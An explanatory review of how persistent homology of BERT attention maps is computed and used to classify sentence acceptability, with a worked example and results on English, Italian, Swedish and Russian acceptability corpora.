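# Persistent homology of attention maps as a probe of syntax and discourse in language models

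## What are attention maps, and what does persistent homology measure?

Persistent homology is a method from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies properties of shapes that don't change under stretching and bending. It takes a set of points or a network, joins the closest parts first and then more distant ones, and records how the parts are connected at each stage. Attention maps are tables of numbers inside a language model. They set how much each piece of a text contributes when the model updates its internal description of every other piece.

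Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, described their work as the first attempt to apply topological methods to attention maps. They wanted to detect machine-written text, and within a year researchers were also using these methods to study grammar. The wider field is small. Uchendu and Le (2025), in *Unveiling Topological Structures from Language*, found 100 papers that apply topological data analysis (the family of methods that includes persistent homology) to text or speech, the earliest from 2012.

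### From a sentence to an attention map

A language model works on vectors, which are lists of numbers. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. Most of the topological work on syntax uses BERT, a model from Google with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Common words usually stay whole, while rarer ones are split. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 8% of words were split in the newspaper text it examined. BERT also adds special tokens that don't stand for words, including [CLS] at the start of the text and [SEP] at the end or between two texts. "I love you" therefore becomes five tokens.

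The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer replaces every token's vector with a new one that includes information from the other tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. The hidden state of "bank" can differ between a sentence about rivers and one about money. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) presented two versions of its model. The smaller one, BERT-base, has 12 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 768 numbers.

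The mixing of information between tokens happens in components called attention heads. Serret (2026), in *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*, likens a head to a database lookup. From each token's hidden state the head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. To update token i, it multiplies i's query with the key of each token j (a dot product) and divides by the square root of the vectors' length. That gives a score s(i, j). The head then turns the scores into weights:

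a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / (exp(s(i, 1)) + exp(s(i, 2)) + … + exp(s(i, n)))

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights for token i add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output for token i is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

The attention map is a table of these weights, with one row and one column per token. Each row sums to 1, but a column need not, since one token can receive large weights from every row. The table is generally not symmetric. Saying that token i "attends" to token j means only that a(i, j) is large.

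BERT-base has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so a single sentence yields 144 attention maps, which differ greatly. Clark and colleagues found one head in which direct objects put their largest weight on their verb 86.8% of the time. The best fixed guess, that the verb is two words back, was right 40% of the time. Clark and colleagues also found that over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to [SEP]. Researchers now call a token like this an attention sink, because it draws much of the attention regardless of the text's content. A map may therefore reflect grammar or a pattern that has little to do with it, such as a sink, and a summary of the map could pick up either.

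BERT is an encoder, so every token can attend to tokens on both sides of it. GPT-type models are decoders, which produce text from left to right, and each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the Transformer design behind both, enforces this by setting the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, so that their weights are exactly zero. Half of a decoder's attention map is therefore empty, and the first token always gives itself a weight of 1.

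The two kinds also learn differently. A GPT-type model learns to predict the next token. BERT learned to recover 15% of the tokens in a text, which were hidden, from the context on both sides, and to judge whether one passage really followed another. This training used no grammar labels, so if BERT's attention maps track grammar, the model learned that from the text.

### Components, loops and barcodes

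Topology describes a shape by counting features. The simplest is the connected component, a part in which you can get from any point to any other without leaving the shape. The next is the cycle or loop, a closed path around a hole. The counts are called Betti numbers, with β0 for components and β1 for loops. A circle has one of each. Two separate circles have two of each (Kemme and Agyingi, 2025, *Persistent Homology*).

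Data usually arrives as scattered points. *Algebraic Topology for Data Scientists* (2023) gives the example of N points arranged in a ring, which look like a circle but, strictly speaking, are N separate components with no loop. Persistent homology recovers the circle by joining the points as a distance threshold grows. The usual rule, given by Otter, Porter and colleagues (2015) in *A Roadmap for the Computation of Persistent Homology*, is to draw an edge between two points once their distance is no larger than the threshold, and to fill in a triangle once all three of its edges are there.

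If five points sit at the corners of a regular pentagon with sides of length 1, any two of them are either 1 apart, along a side, or about 1.62 apart, along a diagonal.

| Threshold distance | Components (β0) | Loops (β1) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 5 | 0 |
| From 1 to just under 1.62 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.62 and above | 1 | 0 |

At distance 1, all five sides appear, joining the points into one component and forming a loop. At 1.62, the diagonals appear and triangles fill the interior, so the loop disappears. This growing sequence of shapes is called a filtration. A feature's birth is the threshold at which it appears, and its death is the threshold at which it disappears. The barcode shows each feature as a bar from birth to death. The pentagon's barcode has five bars for components, all starting at 0. Four end at 1, and the fifth never ends because the points stay connected from then on. The loop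 has one bar, from 1 to 1.62.

A slightly uneven ring would be more informative, because its four finite component bars would end at four different distances, equal to the four smallest gaps between neighbours. The loop would be born when the fifth and widest gap closed. Component bars show how tightly the parts cluster, and loop bars show whether the links run around a hole.

Behind the counts is some linear algebra. The boundary of an edge is its two end points. Add the boundaries of several edges, with the rule that anything appearing twice cancels, and a cycle is a set of edges whose boundaries cancel completely. A triangle's boundary is its three edges, which also form a cycle, but one that the triangle fills. β1 is the number of independent cycles minus the number of independent cycles that triangles fill. At distance 1 the pentagon has one cycle and no triangles, so β1 is 1. At 1.62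 it has all ten possible edges, which make six independent cycles, and its triangles fill all six. (The triangles matter: as Perez and Reinauer (2022), in *The Topological BERT*, point out, a cycle in a filtration made only of points and edges never dies.)

Several groups, including Vanessa Robins and the team of Herbert Edelsbrunner, David Letscher and Afra Zomorodian, independently introduced persistent homology between about 1999 and 2002. But *A Brief History of Persistence* (Perea, 2018) traces the idea back to Patrizio Frosini's work of 1992.

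Part of the method's appeal is a stability theorem from 2007, which Perea also recounts. If no value in the filtration moves by more than some small amount, then no bar's end points move by more than that amount, except that very short bars may appear or disappear. Small amounts of noise in the data therefore change the barcode only slightly. Otter and colleagues warn against the common practice of always reading long bars as real structure and short ones as noise, since in some applications the short and medium bars carry the information. There is no obvious reason to trust this rule of thumb for attention maps, because nobody knows in advance what shape an attention map should have.

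### How researchers test for grammar

Most of the tests on syntax use acceptability judgements, which are speakers' judgements of whether a sentence is well formed. Linguists have built theories on them for some sixty years. *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (Cherniavskii, Tulchinskii et al., 2022) gives "What did Betsy paint a picture of?" as an acceptable English example and "Maryann should leaving" as an unacceptable one. A classifier has to reproduce these judgements.

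Attention maps can come from a frozen or a fine-tuned model. A frozen model keeps the weights it had after its general training. A fine-tuned model has been trained further on the task itself, here on sentences with acceptability labels, which in BERT's case normally adjusts every weight. Good results from a fine-tuned model's attention maps are harder to interpret because the labels have already shaped the maps, so the frozen model provides better evidence of what a model learned from plain text.

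A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's internal values while the model itself stays frozen. Clark and colleagues trained one to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. Given the attention maps and standard word vectors, it was right for 77% of words, compared with 34.5% for the best single head and 26.3% for always choosing the next word. So the maps together contain a good deal of syntactic information, though no single head holds much of it. However, a probe's success does not show that the model uses the information, and the probe may have learned some of the task from its own training. The same caution applies to a classifier that takes barcode measurements from a frozen BERT, since it is also a probe.

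Scoring needs some care. In the English test set that Perez and Reinauer used, 70% of the sentences are acceptable, so a program that always answers "acceptable" is right 70% of the time. Many studies therefore report the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. Let a be the number of sentences a classifier correctly accepts, d the number it correctly rejects, b the number it wrongly accepts and c the number it wrongly rejects. Then

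MCC = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c))

The score runs from −1 to 1. A perfect classifier gets 1, and one that always gives the same answer gets 0 by convention, because the formula then divides zero by zero. Suppose that 70 of 100 sentences are acceptable, and a classifier correctly accepts 60 of them and correctly rejects 15 of the other 30. Its accuracy is 75%, only 5 points above always guessing "acceptable", but its MCC is about 0.38. By contrast, Cherniavskii and colleagues report a baseline that uses a frozen multilingual model, XLM-R, and gets an accuracy of 85.4% on Italian sentences with an MCC of exactly zero.

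### Why put the two together

An attention map can be read as a network, with tokens as nodes and attention weights as the strength of the links. Kushnareva and colleagues do this for "I love you" with one of BERT's heads. Ignoring links weaker than 0.2, they get five nodes and six edges, which form one component with two loops. At a higher cut-off, both loops break and one component splits off. At a high enough cut-off, only five isolated tokens remain. Strong attention corresponds to short distance here, so raising the cut-off is like reducing the distance in the pentagon example.

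The numbers of edges, components and loops all depend on the chosen cut-off. Kushnareva and colleagues treat this instability as the main reason for using persistent homology, because a barcode covers every cut-off at once.

Barcodes also make it easier to compare sentences of different lengths. A sentence of eight tokens gives a table of 64 weights and a sentence of twenty gives 400, with no natural way to match their cells. Their barcodes can be compared, at least roughly, through numbers such as the average bar length. Sentence length can still affect these numbers, though. Cherniavskii and colleagues count one fewer finite component bar than there are tokens, so a longer sentence has more bars and their total length will tend to grow. The average could also change, because each row spreads a total weight of 1 over more tokens.

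A barcode is also useful because it depends on the relations among all the tokens. The single-head test that found the direct-object head uses only the largest weight in each row. Whether a group of tokens is connected, or whether strong links form a ring, depends on the whole network of tokens, and it seems at least plausible that a badly formed sentence would change these patterns.

A drawback of barcodes is that they don't record which token is which, so shuffling the node labels leaves the bars unchanged. A barcode therefore can't identify the subject of a sentence or the verb that should agree with it. It can reflect grammar only indirectly, if the model distributes its attention differently over grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and that difference is still detectable without the labels. Many other things could also change a barcode, including sentence length and attention to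 [SEP]. Barcodes may therefore mostly reflect simpler properties of the text and the attention mechanism rather than the model's linguistic knowledge.

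## How is an attention map turned into topological features?

The method dates from 2020, when Kushnareva, Piontkovski and Piontkovskaya described its first version in *Betti numbers of attention graphs is all you really need* (2022). The paper became public in 2022, but Perez and Reinauer cite it as an anonymous submission to a 2020 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

The three researchers fine-tuned BERT separately for three tasks: judging whether a sentence is acceptable, sorting film reviews into positive and negative, and spotting spam. In the attention map of each of the 144 heads, they kept only the links with weights above a cut-off, ignored the links' direction, and counted the components and cycles. Repeating this at six cut-offs gave 1,728 counts per text. They then predicted the label from these counts using logistic regression, a simple classifier that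 multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds the results. Its accuracy was within about one percentage point of the fine-tuned BERT's on all three tasks, although the counts contained no information about the words in the text or their order.

In 2021, Kushnareva and colleagues extended the method to detect machine-written text, adding barcodes and comparisons with common attention patterns. Cherniavskii and colleagues then applied the extended method to grammar. Most later studies change only one or two of the steps.

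### From weights to distances

An attention map gives two weights for every pair of tokens, a(i, j) and a(j, i), while an ordinary graph needs one. The first step is therefore to symmetrise the map, which means combining the two weights with some function f. Subtracting the result from 1 turns strong attention into a short distance:

d(i, j) = 1 − f(a(i, j), a(j, i))

Cherniavskii and colleagues take the larger of the two weights, so two tokens are close if either attends strongly to the other. The web page *Computing topological features of a graph/point cloud* gives the same rule for HuBERT, a speech model. *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability* (AlMarri, 2026) uses the mean instead. Perez and Reinauer tried the maximum, the mean, the minimum and the product. The last two make tokens close only if the attention is mutual.

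Fewer of these rules work for decoders. A token in a decoder can't attend to later tokens, so one of the two weights between any pair is always zero, and the minimum and the product would put every pair at distance 1. The maximum keeps the other weight and the mean halves it, so both give the same order of edges. *What are you sinking?* (2025) applies the 1 − attention rule to decoders from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, among others.

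These "distances" aren't true distances, because they can violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Suppose two words each give a weight of 0.9 to [SEP] and none to each other. They are then 1 apart, but the route through [SEP] is only 0.2 long. The construction still works, as AlMarri notes, because it only has to put the edges in order. But the picture of points scattered in space is only a loose analogy for an attention map.

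The filtration then adds edges from shortest to longest, as in the pentagon example. If a new edge connects tokens in different components, the components merge and one H0 bar ends. If the tokens are already connected, the edge closes a cycle and an H1 bar begins.

The merging edges form a minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the tokens at the lowest total length. Kruskal's algorithm builds such a tree by adding the shortest edges first and skipping any that would close a cycle. The finite H0 bars therefore have the same lengths as the tree's edges. Cherniavskii and colleagues call the average of these lengths H0M. It is low when strong links connect the whole text and high when at least some tokens have only weak links to the rest.

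The H0 bars record only the lengths of a tree's edges, not how the edges are arranged. For the sentence "There is snowing today.", Cherniavskii and colleagues show one head in which most tokens attend to the next token, making the tree a chain, and another in which most attend to [SEP], making it a star. A chain and a star with the same edge lengths would have identical H0 bars.

### A worked example

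*Can BERT eat RuCoLA?* (Proskurina, Piontkovskaya and Artemova, 2023) prints one attention map in full, for the sentence "John sang beautifully". The weights are rounded, so some rows don't add up to exactly 1.

| From \ to | [CLS] | John | sang | beautifully | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| John | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| sang | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
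| beautifully | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| [SEP] | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

The attention weight from "John" to "sang" is 0.59, and the weight from "sang" to "John" is 0.35. Under the maximum rule, the edge between them has weight 0.59 and length 0.41, the shortest of the ten edges. The next table shows all ten being added in order of length. Its two columns for cycles differ in whether the filtration fills in triangles.

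| Distance | New edge | Components | Cycles, graph only | Cycles, triangles filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | John–sang | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.68 | [CLS]–beautifully | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.71 | sang–beautifully | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.72 | [CLS]–[SEP] | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | John–beautifully | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.83 | sang–[SEP] | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.85 | [CLS]–sang, beautifully–[SEP] | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.93 | John–[SEP] | 1 | 5 | 0 |
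| 0.97 | [CLS]–John | 1 | 6 | 0 |

The first four edges connect all the tokens. The H0 bars have lengths 0.41, 0.68, 0.71 and 0.72, which add up to 2.52, so their mean, H0M, is 0.63.

The fifth edge closes a triangle between the three words. This creates a cycle that never ends in the graph-only version, but in the version that fills triangles, the cycle is filled as soon as it forms, so its bar has length zero. The edge between "sang" and [SEP] at 0.83 completes a ring through "sang", [SEP], [CLS] and "beautifully". No edge crosses the ring yet, so no triangle can fill it until both diagonals appear at 0.85. With triangles filled, the whole map therefore has a single H1 bar of non-zero length, from 0.83 to 0.85.

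The special tokens have a large influence on this barcode. Two of the four tree edges involve [CLS] or [SEP], and without these tokens only two bars would remain, 0.41 and 0.71, with an average of 0.56. But the two largest weights in the map, 0.76 and 0.70, which are the special tokens' attention to themselves, have no effect on the barcode, because an edge from a token to itself doesn't connect it to any other token.

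The choice of symmetrising rule changes the numbers a good deal:

| Rule | Merge distances | H0M |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.41, 0.68, 0.71, 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Mean | 0.53, 0.75, 0.785, 0.835 | 0.725 |
| Minimum | 0.65, 0.78, 0.86, 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Product | 0.79, 0.94, 0.96, 0.997 | 0.92 |

The mean gives the same tree as the maximum but adds the edges in a different order. The edge between [CLS] and [SEP] moves from last to second, because they attend to each other about equally (0.28 and 0.22). The edge between [CLS] and "beautifully" moves from second to last, because the attention weight from "beautifully" to [CLS] is 0.32 but only 0.01 in the other direction. So H0M values aren't comparable between studies that use different rules, even for the same sentence and head.

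### Counts at fixed thresholds

Kushnareva and colleagues computed no barcodes in the 2020 paper, arguing that counting components and cycles is enough. In a graph-only filtration, every component starts at the beginning and no cycle ever ends, so the two counts at every threshold determine the barcode exactly.

The argument also shows that every edge in the graph-only barcode either ends an H0 bar or starts an H1 bar. The barcode is therefore just a sorted list of all the edge lengths, divided into those that belong to the tree and those that don't. The final number of cycles depends only on the sentence's length, so five tokens always end up with six cycles. Six thresholds give only a coarse version of this list of edge lengths.

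The example map gives these counts at three thresholds. Here the threshold applies to the weight, so a higher one leaves fewer edges.

| Weight threshold | Edges | Components | Independent cycles | Strongly connected components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

The number of independent cycles equals the number of edges minus the number of tokens plus the number of components. At a threshold of 0.1, that is 8 − 5 + 1 = 4. The single cycle at 0.25 depends on the edge between "John" and "beautifully", whose printed weight is exactly 0.25, so a threshold of 0.26 would remove the cycle.

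The last column uses the directions of the links. A strongly connected component is a group in which you can get from any token to any other by following the arrows. At 0.1 the undirected graph is in one piece, but the directed graph splits into the three words and the two special tokens. "Sang" and "beautifully" both attend to the special tokens, which attend only to each other and themselves. The undirected counts don't reflect this asymmetry, so in their 2021 study Kushnareva and colleagues also counted the directed graph's strongly connected components, edges and simple cycles.

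A simple cycle is any closed route that doesn't visit a token twice, and there can be many more of these than independent cycles. The undirected graph at 0.1 has 12 simple cycles but only 4 independent ones, because the others are combinations of those four. The number of simple cycles can grow exponentially with the size of the graph, so Proskurina and colleagues stop counting at 500. (They also describe the first Betti number as a count of simple cycles, but it counts independent ones.)

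Proskurina and colleagues introduced two more features of the undirected graph. The first, chordality, is whether every cycle of four or more edges has a shortcut, meaning an edge between two of its tokens that aren't neighbours on the cycle. The example graph is chordal at 0.1 but would not be at 0.16, where the ring of "sang", [SEP], [CLS] and "beautifully" has no shortcut. The same ring produced the only visible H1 bar, so chordality is closely related to the triangle-filled barcode.

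The second, the matching number, is the largest number of edges you can choose so that no two share a token. At 0.1 it is 2, the maximum for five tokens, for instance with the edges John–sang and [CLS]–[SEP]. The matching number can't exceed half the number of tokens, so it is likely to grow with sentence length. Proskurina and colleagues hoped that chordality would reflect groups of subject, verb and object, and that the matching number would reflect segments such as subordinate clauses. The definitions don't guarantee either connection, since neither feature uses information about what the tokens are.

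### Barcode statistics and distances to patterns

Reducing each barcode to summary statistics is the simplest way to give a classifier the same number of inputs for every sentence. Kushnareva and colleagues used the sum, mean and variance of the bar lengths, the number of bars, the number that begin or end before or after certain thresholds, the start and end of the longest finite bar, and the entropy of the barcode.

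Entropy measures how evenly the total length is spread over the bars. It is the sum of −p log p over all bars, where p is a bar's share of the total length. The four H0 bars in the example have an entropy of 1.36, close to the maximum of 1.39 that four equal bars would give. One very long bar and three short ones would give a much lower value.

AlMarri uses only H0 bars and describes each head by ten numbers, which are the mean, standard deviation, five percentiles, maximum, sum and entropy. With 144 heads, that makes 1,440 features per sentence. Many of these features must overlap heavily, because in a sentence like the example, all ten numbers for a head come from four merge distances. Proskurina and colleagues start with a larger set of features and compress it to at most 200 combined features before training their classifier.

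The third family in the 2021 recipe compares the attention map with fixed patterns. Clark and colleagues had found heads that mostly attend to the previous token, the next token, [CLS], [SEP] or punctuation. Kushnareva and colleagues write each pattern as a table P, with a 1 wherever the pattern has a link and a 0 everywhere else, and measure how far the map A is from it:

distance = ‖A − P‖ / √(‖A‖² + ‖P‖²)

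Here ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A. The result is 0 if the two tables are identical and 1 if they have no links in common. The formula gives 0.84 for "attend to the next token" and 0.77 for "attend to [SEP]" when applied directly to the example map's weights. The map is closer to the second pattern mainly because the weight from [SEP] to itself is 0.76.

These pattern distances aren't topological, because they depend on the positions of the tokens, which don't affect a barcode. Cherniavskii and colleagues combine all three families in the classifier they label "TDA" (for topological data analysis), so if that classifier does well, it may be partly due to the pattern distances or to plain counts of edges. Their results for H0M alone are a cleaner test of topology.

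### Persistence images

To keep more of the barcode than a few statistics, Perez and Reinauer used persistence images, a technique from *Persistence Images* by Adams, Chepushtanova and colleagues (2015). Each bar becomes a point on a plane, with its birth on one axis and its death on the other. A small bell-shaped bump replaces each point, and the bumps add up to a surface. A grid divides the plane into pixels, and each pixel's value is the volume under the surface above it. The resulting table has the same size however many bars there are. Adams and colleagues proved that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the image.

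The method's settings include the width of the bumps, the resolution of the grid and the area it covers. Each region of the plane can also have its own weight. In the graph-only version, Perez and Reinauer gave less weight to cycles that appear after distance 0.8, where the links are weak.

In attention graphs, all H0 bars start at 0, so their points lie on a single line and most of the plane is empty. Perez and Reinauer use a strip of 5 by 50 pixels for these points, with each pixel covering 0.02 along the long side. In the example, the bars that end at 0.68, 0.71 and 0.72 would fall within about two pixels of each other and largely blur together.

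Every head yields one strip for components and one for cycles, so a sentence becomes 288 images with 72,000 pixels in total. A typical sentence in Perez and Reinauer's English acceptability data has 11 tokens, and its 144 attention maps hold about 17,400 weights. The topological description of such a sentence is therefore about four times larger than the data it summarises. Its advantage is that it has the same format for every sentence. They give the images to a convolutional neural network, a type of network designed for pictures, whereas most other acceptability studies use logistic regression.

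### Which filtration to use

Perez and Reinauer compared three types of filtration on CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, the standard English collection of sentences labeled for acceptability. Two are the graph-only and triangle-filled versions from the worked example. Filling the triangles also adds a third kind of feature, cavities enclosed by triangles. The last type, the directed filtration, keeps both weights of each pair as separate arrows and fills a triangle only if its arrows don't run in a circle.

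The table shows the time taken to classify a sentence with each filtration, as a multiple of the time BERT alone takes, and the MCC after training BERT for 4 or 20 epochs. The first two rows use the maximum rule.

| Filtration | Time relative to BERT | MCC, 4 rounds | MCC, 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph only | about 2 times | 0.539 | 0.591 |
| Triangles filled | about 20 times | 0.552 | 0.593 |
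| Directed | about 70 times | 0.532 | 0.583 |

Filling the triangles takes ten times as long and improves the score by at most 0.013. The directed filtration is the slowest and scores slightly lower than the other two, although it is the only one that keeps the directions of attention. Perez and Reinauer suggest that the software may have caused the lower score, because it produced directed images with differing ranges of values. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that direction doesn't matter. The results still make the graph-only version the sensible default, and Perez and Reinauer recommend it.

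Filling triangles also doesn't change the H0 bars, as Kushnareva and colleagues point out. A triangle can appear only once its edges have connected its three tokens. H0M is therefore the same in the graph-only and triangle-filled versions, so the choice between them doesn't affect studies that use only H0 features.

The symmetrising rule made little difference on CoLA either. After 4 rounds of training, the scores ranged from 0.524 for the product to 0.548 for the minimum. The rule mattered much more on film reviews, so Perez and Reinauer's conclusion that the choice isn't crucial seems too general. With a classifier whose settings they had tuned on CoLA, the product's MCC on the reviews was only 0.130 after 4 rounds, compared with 0.776 for the maximum. Tuning the settings on the reviews raised the product's MCC to 0.571, still well below the others. The product probably did worse because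 the reviews average 88 tokens, so the individual weights are small and their products are close to zero. Almost all the distances would then be close to 1 and hard to separate in the images.

All three filtrations describe one attention map at a time. *HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026) follows the attention graph from layer to layer to detect false statements made by decoder models. It averages the heads in each layer and keeps only the strongest links as edges. A link that is strong in one layer may be weak in the next, and an ordinary filtration can only add edges, so *HalluZig* uses a zigzag filtration, which can also remove them. Between two layers, the filtration first adds the second layer's edges to those of the first, then removes the edges that the second layer lacks.

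Each bar in this barcode spans the layers through which a cycle survives, while a bar in the other barcodes spans a range of attention strengths. Samaga and colleagues summarise the bars with persistence images, entropy or a Betti curve, which gives the number of bars present at each stage. The counts from the 2020 paper are in effect a Betti curve over attention strength instead of layers, sampled at six points.

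### Computing cost

Computation time depends mainly on whether the features involve cycles. Kushnareva and colleagues calculate that the H0 features, the pattern distances and most of the threshold counts take time proportional to the number of edges, which is roughly the square of the number of tokens. The time BERT takes to compute attention grows at least that fast, so for long texts, computing these features scales no worse than running the model. Simple cycles and H1 barcodes take longer, and they report that leaving these out saves a lot of time and reduces accuracy only slightly.

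Cherniavskii and colleagues timed feature computation on a 512-token text, their worst case, using an older graphics processor. Computing H0M for all 144 heads took 2.41 seconds. Representation Topology Divergence (RTD), which compares the attention graphs of two sentences using H1 barcodes, took 94.5 seconds. Sentences in acceptability tests are much shorter, and computing all the features for one of their collections took at most two hours. Barcode features accounted for 70% of that time, threshold counts 24% and pattern distances 6%.

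The multiples of 2, 20 and 70 from Perez and Reinauer are partly due to their software. The slowest step was drawing the persistence images, which ran on a CPU while BERT ran on a GPU. A faster implementation might reduce these multiples, but the directed filtration also needed so much memory that their timings for it stop at 80 tokens.

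## Can the features tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones?

Three studies have trained classifiers on topological features to label single sentences as acceptable or unacceptable, with similar results. These classifiers do much better than a simple classifier on a frozen model, but the features add little to a fine-tuned model, and much of that gain disappears on new sentences.

### The sentences

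Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) introduced CoLA, the standard collection of English sentences labelled for acceptability, in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*. They took 10,657 example sentences from 23 linguistics publications and, where possible, kept the original linguists' judgements. They left out sentences that only break style rules, such as the rule against ending a sentence with a preposition, and sentences with made-up words.

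Seventeen of the publications supply the 8,551 training sentences and the in-domain evaluation sentences. The other six supply the out-of-domain sentences, so a classifier can't do well on those by learning the habits of particular authors. Each group has a development set, which researchers normally use to choose settings, and a test set for the final score. Warstadt and colleagues kept the test labels private, so many published scores, including most of those below, are for the development sets. The development sets have 527 in-domain and 516 out-of-domain sentences.

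Trotta, Guarasci and colleagues built the Italian counterpart, ItaCoLA, by copying 9,722 sentences by hand from linguistics publications (*Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Acceptability Judgments with the Italian CoLA corpus*, 2021). The sentences average six tokens. The training, development and test sets all draw on the same publications, so ItaCoLA itself has no out-of-domain sentences.

The Swedish collection, *DaLAJ* (Volodina, Ali Mohammed and Klezl, 2021), is quite different. Its 9,596 sentences come from essays by people learning Swedish as a second language. Each unacceptable sentence has one error in choosing or forming a word, so DaLAJ mainly tests vocabulary.

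RuCoLA, the Russian collection (Mikhailov, Shamardina and colleagues, 2022), has 9,837 in-domain sentences from linguistics publications and school grammar exams. Nine translation and paraphrasing models produced its 3,608 out-of-domain sentences, and paid native speakers judged them. Some of the models' sentences are grammatical but make no sense, such as the Russian for "Luke stops luck from doing this."

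| Collection | Acceptable share | Acceptable example | Unacceptable example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 70.5% | The gardener planted roses in the garden. | Who do you think that will question Seamus first? |
| ItaCoLA | 84.5% | Questa donna mi ha colpito. (This woman has impressed me.) | Questa donna mi hanno colpito. (This woman have impressed me.) |
| DaLAJ | 50% | Jag kände mig jättekonstig. (I felt very strange.) | Alla blir busiga med sociala medier. (meant as: Everyone is busy with social media.) |
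| RuCoLA | 71.8% | Ya obnaruzhil ego lezhaschego odnogo na krovati. (I found him alone, lying in bed.) | Ivan prileg, chtoby on otdokhnul. (Ivan lay down in order that he has a rest.) |

The Swedish error is typical of a learner, because "busiga" looks like "busy" but means "mischievous".

People don't fully agree with the labels either. Warstadt and colleagues asked five linguistics PhD students to judge 200 CoLA sentences. Measured against the published labels, the students' average MCC was 0.697, and their majority view contradicted 13% of the labels. A classifier that scores well above 0.7 has therefore probably learned something about the linguistics publications the labels came from, as well as about English.

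The students did better on the out-of-domain sentences (0.738) than on the in-domain ones (0.644). People also did better on RuCoLA's out-of-domain sentences (0.67 against 0.57). So if a classifier does worse on new sources, it's probably not because the sentences are harder for everyone.

### Logistic regression on BERT and XLM-R

Cherniavskii and colleagues trained logistic regression classifiers on features from English, Italian and Swedish BERT models and from the multilingual model XLM-R. One version used only H0M, the average length of a head's component bars, which gives 144 numbers per sentence. The other used all the features, including edge counts and distances to attention patterns.

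They tested each model both frozen and after four epochs (passes through the training sentences) of fine-tuning. The baseline was the model's own predictions if it was fine-tuned, or a linear classifier trained on its pooled vector, a summary of the sentence, if it was frozen. The table gives the MCC for the three BERT models.

| BERT model and evaluation set | Frozen: baseline | Frozen: H0M | Frozen: all features | Fine-tuned: baseline | Fine-tuned: H0M | Fine-tuned: all features |
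|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, in-domain | 0.037 | 0.338 | 0.420 | 0.580 | 0.635 | 0.725 |
| English, out-of-domain | 0.082 | 0.372 | 0.420 | 0.536 | 0.542 | 0.565 |
| Italian, development | 0.032 | 0.124 | 0.478 | 0.351 | 0.361 | 0.597 |
| Italian, test | 0.140 | 0.055 | 0.352 | 0.382 | 0.370 | 0.424 |
| Swedish, development | 0.183 | 0.387 | 0.243 | 0.462 | 0.542 | 0.442 |
| Swedish, test | 0.188 | 0.169 | 0.289 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.478 |

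The frozen English model gives the best evidence that attention maps contain information about acceptability. Acceptability labels had no influence on these maps, and the classifier did as well on new publications as on familiar ones. H0M alone reached 0.372 out-of-domain, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the pattern distances.

On in-domain English sentences, the full feature set raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 83.1% to 88.6%, or about 29 more correct answers out of 527. On out-of-domain sentences, accuracy rose from 81.0% to 82.1%, or about six more correct answers out of 516, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

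The full feature set did not improve the fine-tuned Swedish BERT, and H0M alone did much worse than the baseline on the test set. Cherniavskii and colleagues suggest that the features may miss errors of word choice and word formation. This seems plausible because replacing one word with a similar one need not change how the tokens connect. The features raised the fine-tuned XLM-R's score on the same test set slightly, from 0.297 to 0.322, but it remained far behind the Swedish BERT.

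Cherniavskii and colleagues report improvements of up to 0.14 for English, 0.24 for Italian and 0.08 for Swedish. These figures match the gains of the fine-tuned BERT models on the in-domain English set and the Italian and Swedish development sets. On the test sets, the full feature set raised the Italian score by only 0.042 and lowered the Swedish score by 0.022. The larger figures are therefore a poor guide to how much the features would help with new sentences.

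### Persistence images alone

Perez and Reinauer gave a convolutional network only persistence images, so its input did not include the words, the pattern distances or BERT's own predictions. They fine-tuned BERT on CoLA for 4, 10 or 20 epochs and computed the images from the attention maps of each fine-tuned model. The best topological score in the table is the highest of six obtained with different filtrations and symmetrising rules.

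| Epochs of fine-tuning | BERT | Best topological classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.518 | 0.552 |
| 10 | 0.561 | 0.591 |
| 20 | 0.591 | 0.595 |

After 20 epochs, the two classifiers had nearly equal accuracies of 83.3% and 83.5%. The difference is smaller than the typical variation between repeated runs, which was about 0.3 percentage points. Some of the other topological versions scored slightly below BERT, with the lowest at 0.576.

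Perez and Reinauer conclude that the images appear to contain as much syntactic information as BERT's encoding. But all the images came from fine-tuned models, so the network may have learned to recover BERT's own predictions from the shape of its attention maps.

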